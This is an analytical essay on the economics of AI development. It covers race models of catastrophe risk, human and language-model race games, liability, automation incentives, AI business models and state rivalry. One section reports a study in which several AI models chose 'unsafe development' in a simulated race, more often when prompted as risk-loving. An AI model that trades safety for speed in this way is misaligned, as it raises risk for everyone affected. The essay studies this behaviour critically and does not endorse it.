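A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them. Otherwise, each company keeps some value and one also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving one year ahead of two level rivals gives a company a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

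Besides ordinary impatience, companies race because they are competing for a prize and because part of the risk caused by each company's speed falls on others (the hazard externality). With three companies, each takes into account only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company and maximises their joint value, the answer is 0.25 percent, which just compensates for receiving the profits a month later. For a racing company the threshold is:

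N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. A racing company therefore turns down delays that would be well worth it for the companies as a group. The results are below, and the 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

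| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when the companies race and 6 percent under the common rule. The contest causes part of this 69-point gap, and the companies' failure to count all the hazard they add causes the rest. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If the companies already count all the hazard, removing the contest lowers the probability only from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply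 each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to any reward for speed.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when one removes it first and 20 percent when one removes it second, an average of 44 percent. So the main cause of racing depends on how dangerous the technology is, which people disagree about.

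One company slowing down reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and this achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. When Gan raises every company's safety share to 25 percent, the companies respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 pledge on safety controls, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

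In Gan's model, full sharing of research findings would slow the race. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI and raise the danger for everyone, so each would take the whole danger into account and choose the same pace as under the common rule. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how far ahead a rival is without getting the rival's findings, so the lead remains.

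Real publication would fall short of this ideal because companies would release findings late or withhold some, and foreign rivals could read what they published. The model also covers only the risk of losing control of AI, so its result does not account for people misusing the published findings.

### What Gan assumes, and where the model breaks down

The 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe are inputs, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the returns to research are also assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies with this much to lose to race this hard, not that companies do race or that the contest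 is strong.

The 69-month figure may be unrealistic, because compute would grow to about 2,900 times its starting level in that time while the companies used almost none of it to improve their AI. Investors probably would not pay for such growth with research nearly at a standstill. A milder common rule, which can delay arrival by at most a year, gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. If the other inputs are accepted, that is probably a better guide to what a politically feasible limit could achieve.

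The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads a company to put 50 percent of its compute into research. The same danger is concentrated in less time, so a company can reduce its exposure by moving through the dangerous levels faster. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, the companies put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

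The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past the 50 percent share without any contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give lower median probabilities, of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that the probability should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than for AI in general, which is reasonable. But if a figure like the surveys' is right, the contest is not needed to explain fast development, and the harm from racing is much smaller than the headline numbers.

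The companies in the model also choose one research share at the start and keep it. They do not consider the money they earn from customers, so a company in the model cannot win business by being safer.

### People in a race game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race, in the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. Each round also paid points:

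| Player's own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, or either player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

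Under these rules, a player who stays safe against an unsafe rival does worse than one who matches the rival, even at the highest risk. Over nine rounds, a player who always chooses safe against a rival who always chooses unsafe earns 5.4 points and no prize. A player who matches the rival every time ties, and can expect about 27 points if the maximum risk is 60 percent and 6.8 if it is 90 percent. If both players always stayed safe, each would get 59 points.

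Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that each person's willingness to take risks would influence the choice. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the rival had made one.

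The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. A simpler analysis, which estimates one effect of race position for all situations, does not show that players who were behind took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone should test the patterns with new participants before relying on them.

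In the experiment, rivals' behaviour predicted players' choices much better than the players' own measured taste for risk, which predicted little. This fits the idea that pressure matters more than character. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often the same people would have chosen unsafe development without one.

A laboratory game is also a poor guide to how large any effect would be in a real company. In this game, the risk fell only on the player who took it. In a real race it could also fall on others, which might give companies less reason to be careful, but real companies also have customers, regulators, boards and years in which to think. The game can show that people with no particular love of risk readily copy an unsafe rival, but not whether a board of directors would do the same.

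### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven AI language models and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, people appeared in all eleven groups, while most of the models were concentrated in a few.

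The effect of falling behind also depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the executive as very willing to take risks, those figures changed to 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading, although the incentives were the same. This is evidence against a strong claim that a player's position in a race determines its behaviour, at least for these players.

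The models may not have been responding to the incentives at all. Pham and colleagues separately tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on how the game works. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. An unsafe choice by such a model may be an arithmetic mistake rather than a strategy. The seven models in the main comparison may do better on these tasks, but their choices are not a reliable forecast of how AI agents would run a company.

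### When competition rewards safety

In most of the race models, safety slows a company down and earns it nothing. This is often false in ordinary business, as with airlines, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests it can be false for AI companies too. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that how an AI company makes money can raise or lower its customers' demand for safety and security. A bank that lets an AI system make payments will presumably pay more for reliability than someone who uses a free chatbot for recipes.

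*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even make companies too cautious. In its model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now, or to test it first and perhaps release it later. Releasing early wins a larger market share. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm must pay for part of the harm.

When a product is unlikely to cause harm, competition can make both firms release it too early. Sometimes each does so only because it expects the other to. When harm is more likely, each firm prefers to let its rival go first and learn from the result, so they release early less often than would be best for the two firms together. When harm is even more likely, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

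Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a firm should bear. A firm ignores both the benefits to its customers and the harm to others, and these two errors cancel out if they are in proportion. For example, if customers gain three times as much as the firm earns in profit, the firm captures a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of any harm. This aligns the two firms' combined interests with society's, but it doesn't remove the advantage of going first, so each firm may still release too early.

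These results differ from the "suicide region", where more danger produces more racing, because the models make different assumptions about what happens to a firm that holds back. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits avoids liability, and a firm that releases an unsafe product can withdraw it before it does further harm. In the models with a suicide region, a firm that holds back still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. Competition can therefore reward safety fairly well when the company responsible bears the harm, as it might with a faulty medical tool or a leak of customers' data, but much less well when the harm is irreversible and affects everyone.

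Liability has the same weakness, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a large enough catastrophe may leave no court to sue it in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nevertheless concludes that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. For that to work, companies would have to bear the cost before a catastrophe, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

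But a shared danger does not always lead to a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team chooses complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between teams. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Dziuda and her co-authors, when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, when a company shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the value that every company keeps, and they speed up if it is small.

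Lower risk can prolong a race but make it less dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms race perpetually when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high, in which case a leader may pause. In Gan's model, racing makes catastrophe 69 percentage points more likely than a common rule does if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 21 points more likely if that risk is 25 percent.

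A leading company can relax only if it knows it is well ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safest when they knew nothing about any team's capabilities, but they chose their safety level once and could not react to each other. AI companies can react, so the case for openness about their capabilities is probably stronger than the case for secrecy.

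## How the search for profit steers what AI is built to do

The search for profit influences what kind of AI companies develop as well as how fast they develop it. The race models mostly deal with speed and treat the kind of AI as given. But a company can use the same researchers and computers to build an agent that does an accountant's job, an assistant that helps the accountant, or a system that chooses which advertisements the accountant sees.

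### Where innovation pays

Directed technical change is the economic theory that innovation goes where the expected profit is greatest. John Hicks proposed an early version in 1932, arguing that a high price for labour or any other input encourages inventions that use less of it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later built the idea into models of economic growth. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, considers scientists who can work on either of two technologies, such as machines that replace workers and tools that make workers more productive. Each scientist compares the rewards:

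reward = inventions per scientist × profit on each unit sold × units sold

Scientists move towards the technology where their work pays more. As that technology improves, the goods it produces become cheaper and further work on it pays less, until work on either technology pays the same.

A change in the supply of labour affects the reward in two opposing ways. If there are fewer machinists, a new tool for machinists will sell fewer units. But the goods machinists make also become scarcer and more expensive, so a tool that helps each of them produce more can sell for more. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how readily producers switch between inputs. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in one input's relative price leads producers to use about 2 percent less of it relative to the other. When σ is above 1, the effect of market size is larger, and research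 shifts towards tools for whichever kind of labour is plentiful.

Good historical evidence shows that innovation responds to profit. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut Britain off from American cotton, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. The economist Hanlon, whose work Acemoglu reviews, found a sharp rise in new spinning inventions but not in weaving inventions. More recently, countries whose workforces are ageing faster have filed more patents for automation, but not for other technologies. Germany's Hartz reforms, which weakened protection for workers, coincided with a fall in automation inventions. Laws that change the cost of employing people can therefore probably change what inventors work on.

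Each advance in a field can also make the next one easier. Acemoglu calls the strength of this effect δ. If δ × σ is greater than 1, all research ends up in one technology. For automation, he estimates δ at 0.23 and σ at 1.69, which gives about 0.4. At that value, profit tilts research towards one technology without eliminating the other, which fits the moderate form of the claim about pressures better than the strong form. But the estimate uses patents from 1986 to 2015, and the effect may be stronger in AI, where a few companies build each model on what they learned from the last.

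### When replacing a worker pays

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo divide production into tasks, each of which a firm can give to a worker or a machine. Automation replaces the worker in a task, while augmentation makes the worker more productive at it. A firm automates a task if the machine costs less per unit of output:

machine's rental cost ÷ machine's output < worker's wage ÷ worker's output

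A machine that is slower than a person and makes more mistakes can still meet this condition if it is cheap enough.

Taxes can determine whether a firm uses a worker or software. Suppose a clerk must take home $2.00 for each invoice checked, and the owner of invoice-checking software must receive $2.10. The firm pays these amounts plus tax, so the software is cheaper if the tax on the clerk's work is more than $0.10 higher per invoice than the tax on the software.

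| Taxes | Cost per invoice, clerk | Cost per invoice, software | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $2.10 | Clerk |
| 25.5% on both | $2.68 | $2.82 | Clerk |
| 25.5% on labour, 5% on software | $2.68 | $2.21 | Software |

With unequal taxes, the firm saves 47 cents per invoice by automating, although the software uses 10 cents more of society's resources. The rates are realistic. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective American taxes at 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labour, but 10 percent on software and equipment in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The example treats each tax as a share of the whole payment, whereas the paper applies the tax on capital only to the return after depreciation, which would make the software even cheaper.

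Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4 percent, but the welfare gain would be equivalent to only 0.38 percent of consumption. Firms would stop automating tasks where the machine barely saves money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automating such tasks "so-so automation", which displaces workers without making the economy much more productive.

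Critics question both the argument and the proposed remedy. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, uses the example of self-checkout machines to object that the argument leaves out the productive work shop workers can do once they no longer run the tills. This is a fair point if they find such work quickly. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that very high taxes on AI would move its development offshore without stopping it. If so, competition between countries limits how far any one of them can use taxes to change what companies build.

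### Whether markets automate too much

Acemoglu argues that markets can favour automation for reasons other than tax. A firm that replaces a worker counts the whole wage as a saving. But people who lose their jobs typically see their wages fall by about 15 percent, which suggests that the old wage included a premium over the value of their time elsewhere. Losing that premium costs the worker as much as it saves the firm, so society gains nothing from that part of the saving. If τ stands for the loss that firms ignore, and the two technologies are equally profitable per sale, then:

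best ratio ÷ market ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ / (1 − δσ))

Each ratio compares the level of automation technology with the level of technology that helps workers. Acemoglu estimates τ at 0.07, so the right-hand side is 0.93 to the power of 2.76, or 0.82. The best ratio is therefore 18 percent lower than the one the market produces. A fairly small uncounted loss causes a larger distortion because research responds strongly to profit and past advances make further ones easier.

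The resulting loss of welfare is only about 1 percent of consumption. If only half the workforce earns a premium, the distortion is 9 percent and the welfare loss is 0.2 percent. Some other ways of estimating the model give a distortion as high as 66 percent. The evidence that markets overproduce automation is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they overproduce it.

High markups can also distort innovation. Acemoglu finds that companies selling treatments for existing disease charge much higher markups than companies focused on prevention, and estimates that the market's ratio of curative to preventive technology is more than twice the best one. A similar argument applies to data-driven advertising. Advertisers pay for systems that predict what people will buy, while the people being tracked lose privacy, so companies have too much reason to improve tracking. But those people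 may also get a useful free service, and the company does not capture all of that benefit. Acemoglu estimates distortions for automation, health care and energy but not for advertising, where even the direction of the distortion is harder to determine.

If markets do get the direction wrong, governments could try to correct it. According to *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), whether an innovation is good for workers depends on whether it complements labour, how much labour goes into the goods it helps to make, and how poor the affected workers are. An earlier version (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) gave the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.

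Steering is most valuable where social safety nets work badly, since a government that can cheaply compensate people has less need to protect their jobs. In the 2026 version, the benefit of steering rises as technology devalues labour, then falls past a threshold. Beyond that point, it is better to redistribute income and direct innovation towards human well-being. This seems right, because it makes little sense to distort technology to preserve a very small wage.

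The main reply to the overproduction argument is that firms also profit from tools that help workers. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and produces output worth that much. A tool that raises this output by half is worth up to $30,000 a year to the employer. A system that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000, but only $30,000 if someone must spend half their time checking it. An unreliable replacement may therefore earn its maker no more than a good assistant. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who consider full automation inevitable, point out in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that the use of assistants is limited by the number of people available, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Profit could thus favour assistants while AI is unreliable and replacements later.

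Researchers' values, as well as profit, may push AI towards automation. Acemoglu notes that many AI researchers see matching human performance as the most important and coveted kind of advance. To the extent that this explains the emphasis on automation, a change in what researchers admire would redirect some of their work even if prices and taxes stayed the same.

### How people use AI and who pays for it

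Augmentation, in which a person and the AI work together, has so far kept pace with automation in Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52 percent of conversations on its consumer service as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous edition of its data. Augmentation reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) also found a slight increase in augmentation among customers who connect Claude to their own software. Automation fell sharply among these customers, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

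These figures are only weak evidence about jobs. If an assistant helps nine lawyers do the work of ten, every conversation may count as augmentation even though the firm needs one fewer lawyer. But someone who hands over a whole task may use the time to do something more valuable. Claude's users are also not typical workers. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a survey of about 9,700 of them in which roughly half said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. This suggests that many people could hand over more of their work to AI than they do, but the survey records their opinions, not what their employers have done.

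How a company charges for its AI may matter as much as how people use it. Subscribers pay for answers they find useful, and businesses pay for completed work. Each answer to a free user costs the company money, which makes advertising attractive. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if a company keeps such a promise, advertising gives it a reason to prolong conversations and learn more about its users.

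Anthropic said the following month that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. Its executives may have better principles, but Anthropic also relies much more on business customers and so loses less revenue by refusing ads. Separating the two explanations would require seeing what the same executives would do if they had hundreds of millions of free users to support.

### Three trillion dollars to earn back

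The money companies have already committed to AI adds to the pressure on them to sell it. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together, the four plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

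In principle, money that a company cannot recover should not affect its decisions, but leases and debts require future payments whether or not the data centres earn anything. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If a chip stays competitive for five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes a fifth of the chip's useful life. A company that paused development could still use its chips to run existing models, so debt is mainly a reason to sell AI. It is only indirectly a reason to develop riskier AI, though that reason becomes strong if customers leave for a rival's newer model.

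Borrowing to fund AI gives lenders, as well as shareholders, an interest in rapid sales. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank thought that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. But heavy debt could also slow AI development, because a company that cannot refinance has to stop building.

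Only a few markets are large enough to repay such sums. If the companies must recover $3 trillion over ten years with a 10 percent annual return, they would need about $490 billion a year after running costs. A billion people paying $20 a month would bring in $240 billion a year before costs. Advertising worldwide is worth roughly $1 trillion a year, so AI would have to capture about half of it. But the world's workers earn more than $50 trillion a year, and 1 percent of that would be enough.

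This arithmetic explains why investors are so interested in AI that does paid work, but it does not show that the AI must replace the people who do that work now. If AI tools made workers 2 percent more productive and AI companies kept half the gain, they would also earn about $500 billion a year. The size of the investment favours products for the workplace over entertainment, but doesn't by itself favour automation over augmentation. It may also favour large companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme scenario in which AI concentrates the world economy to an unprecedented degree because advanced systems continue to require large capital expenditure and proprietary knowledge. Carvalho considers this scenario possible but does not predict it.

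### When capital can replace labour

If AI does replace much of the workforce, the effect on incomes depends on how well capital substitutes for labour. Capital here means everything productive other than labour, including buildings, machines and software. Economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1 − a) × L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

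Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is ε, which is a different quantity from the σ in Acemoglu's model. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

capital income ÷ labour income = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K/L)^((ε−1)/ε)

The exponent is positive when ε is greater than 1, so capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates. When ε is less than 1, capital's share falls, because extra machines are of little use without people to operate them. The table starts from an economy in which capital receives a third of all income.

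| Elasticity (ε) | Capital's share after capital per worker grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 70% |
| 2 | 61% | 83% |

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. With an elasticity of 2, a tenfold increase in capital per worker lowers labour's share from 67 to 39 percent but raises the average wage by 72 percent, because total output nearly triples. That result holds for a fixed technology. If new AI also lets machines do tasks that only people could do before, wages can fall too.

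In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use this result to argue that Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book warned of ever more concentrated wealth, was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that accumulation used to correct itself, because when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer became less valuable and the workers needed to use them became more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mainly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck.

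Sufficiently advanced AI and robots would remove that bottleneck. Capital's share of income would then approach 100 percent, and the distribution of income would come to resemble that of wealth, which is much more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and apparently above 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

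Inequality would also keep growing if the rich saved more or earned better returns. If one family's fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another's by 8 percent, the ratio between them doubles about every 38 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning better returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing equipment and techniques that make their plentiful labour more productive.

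Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. A single country would struggle to tax capital this way on its own, because investors could put new money elsewhere. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could put all the returns into the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after about eight years. If it earns 100 percent, as it might in a fully automated economy, this would take about seven months. The need to attract capital would therefore limit redistribution, much as Michel expects it to limit taxes on AI today.

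Critics have attacked different steps of the argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the prediction that labour's share will go to zero from the conclusion that only a global capital tax can then contain inequality. Even if the prediction were true, other measures could weaken the conclusion. Trammell and Patel themselves discuss letting small investors pool their money to earn what large ones do, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth. These measures would slow the divergence but would be hard to enforce on people who could move their capital abroad.

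The technology writer Ben Thompson doubts Trammell and Patel's premises. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property laws stay the same, and he points to the decline of farm work as evidence that people create new kinds of valuable work. The point about property is strong, since shares in a robot company are worth little if nobody enforces the owner's rights. The farming example is weaker because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines could not do, and Trammell and Patel describe a time when no such jobs remain.

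People might still want some things done by a person even when a machine could do them equally well. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that in every canonical model, labour's share of income falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. But human work may be a luxury in the economist's sense, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If the owners of capital always spent a tenth of their income on human performers, teachers and carers, labour's share could not fall to zero, though it could become much smaller than today's and the owners would remain very rich.

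The capital-share result therefore holds, but only if capital remains a good substitute for labour however much capital accumulates. It leads to extreme inequality only if ownership also stays concentrated. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to try to preserve labour's importance permanently by steering technology. Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold suggests something similar, but it is also consistent with the view that steering could do considerable good before labour loses most of its value.

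### Capital as the driver

Marxists make the strongest claim about the role of profit. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI is a product of capitalism's drive to accumulate, and that its development reflects the needs of capital more than those of people. They expect AI to become part of the general conditions of production, as railways and electricity did, so that every business depends on infrastructure that a few companies own.

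The mechanism begins with ordinary competition. Suppose every shoemaker spends $10 to make a pair of shoes, and one finds a machine that reduces the cost to $8. That firm can sell at close to the old price and keep almost $2 extra on each pair. Its rivals must buy the machine or lose their customers, and once they all have it, the price falls and the extra profit disappears. Each firm then needs another innovation to regain it. An owner who dislikes replacing workers can refuse, but will probably be replaced by a competitor who is willing to do it. This structural pressure resembles Dafoe's account of selection between societies, except that firms are eliminated by bankruptcy rather than conquest.

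Marxists add that owners want control over workers as well as lower costs. Machines do not strike, and unemployment makes employed workers more cautious about demanding higher pay. If control matters enough, firms will sometimes automate a task even when the machine costs slightly more than the worker, which they would never do under Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition. The German evidence fits both explanations, because protecting workers makes them both more expensive and more powerful. A better test would compare workplaces with similar labour costs but different histories of strikes.

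Full automation is a problem for Marx's theory that profit ultimately comes from human labour. If machines did all the work, that source would seem to vanish. *Inhuman Power* considers whether an artificial general intelligence could itself count as labour and produce value, so that capitalism might continue without human workers. Trammell and Patel describe a similar outcome with a simpler model, in which the owners of robots collect the income the robots produce.

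The Marxist account explains well why appeals to executives' consciences often achieve little, and why companies look for uses of AI that somebody will pay for. It explains less well why capitalist countries with different populations and labour laws have invented different amounts of automation, or why companies under similar pressure from investors have made different choices about advertising. Profit was a powerful cause in all these cases, but what was profitable depended on conditions that governments could partly change.

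The account also implies that ending private ownership would remove the main pressure, which would be true only if that pressure came from capital in particular. The Soviet Union had no private capitalists, yet it built nuclear weapons and spent heavily on military technology because it had a powerful rival.

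## How rivalry between states changes what gets built

States that fear each other build things no private customer would pay for, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They also influence what companies build by buying from them, subsidising them and restricting whom they can sell to. For AI, this influence matters more than what states build themselves, because companies develop the most capable systems.

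### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when measures that make one state safer make its rival less safe. If a country builds missiles to deter an attack, its neighbour can't be sure they are only for deterrence and may build missiles too. Both countries have then paid for missiles without becoming safer.

The dilemma is especially awkward with a general-purpose technology, one used throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. A data centre that runs chatbots can also analyse satellite photographs or look for weaknesses in another country's software, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. A cautious rival will therefore prepare for the military use even if the owner has only commercial plans. Those preparations give the owner's government a reason to want its own military and intelligence tools, which it can get fairly cheaply because companies have already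 paid for most of the development.

### Two centuries of rivalry and adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at The Economist, tested whether rivalry between states speeds up the spread of technology. They argue that established businesses often persuade governments to obstruct new technologies, and that governments are more likely to resist this lobbying when they fear falling behind other states.

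They tracked the use of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, for a total of more than 90,000 yearly observations. They measured adoption as growth in use per person. They stopped counting a technology once the country that used it most began to give it up, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not be counted as falling behind.

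Their measure of rivalry is how evenly power is spread among states. They averaged each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use, and combined the results for all n states:

concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The score is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if a single state has all the power. Five states with 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the world's power would score 0.32, which is near the historical average.

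When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, use grew 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. At the faster rate, use per person doubles in 12 or 13 years rather than 16 or 17. The effect was about 20 percent larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which help little against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

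Sweden's railways illustrate the mechanism. The Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years rejecting state funding for railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and parliament met the following month. It soon agreed to large public investments in railways, which the future finance minister Johan August Gripenstedt defended by comparing railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

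Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the number of observations makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. Milner and Solstad also averaged the data into 188 yearly figures and found the same pattern. But consecutive years are similar and there is only one world history, so something else that changed along with the balance of power could explain part of the result.

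The findings also have limits when applied to AI. They concern adoption, and Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of these twenty technologies. A world with two dominant powers counts as less competitive than one with many, so the study does not predict that a contest between the United States and China would speed up adoption. The two countries are also fighting over cutting-edge technology whose supply states restrict, such as chipmaking equipment, and Milner and Solstad say their theory may apply less well to technology of this kind.

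### What rivalry has added to AI

Export controls have had the most visible effect on products. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, and that the United States banned it too in April 2025. Nobody would have designed the H20 without the controls. Huawei would probably have made AI chips anyway, since China already wanted its own chip industry, but it would have had fewer customers if Nvidia's best chips had been available in China.

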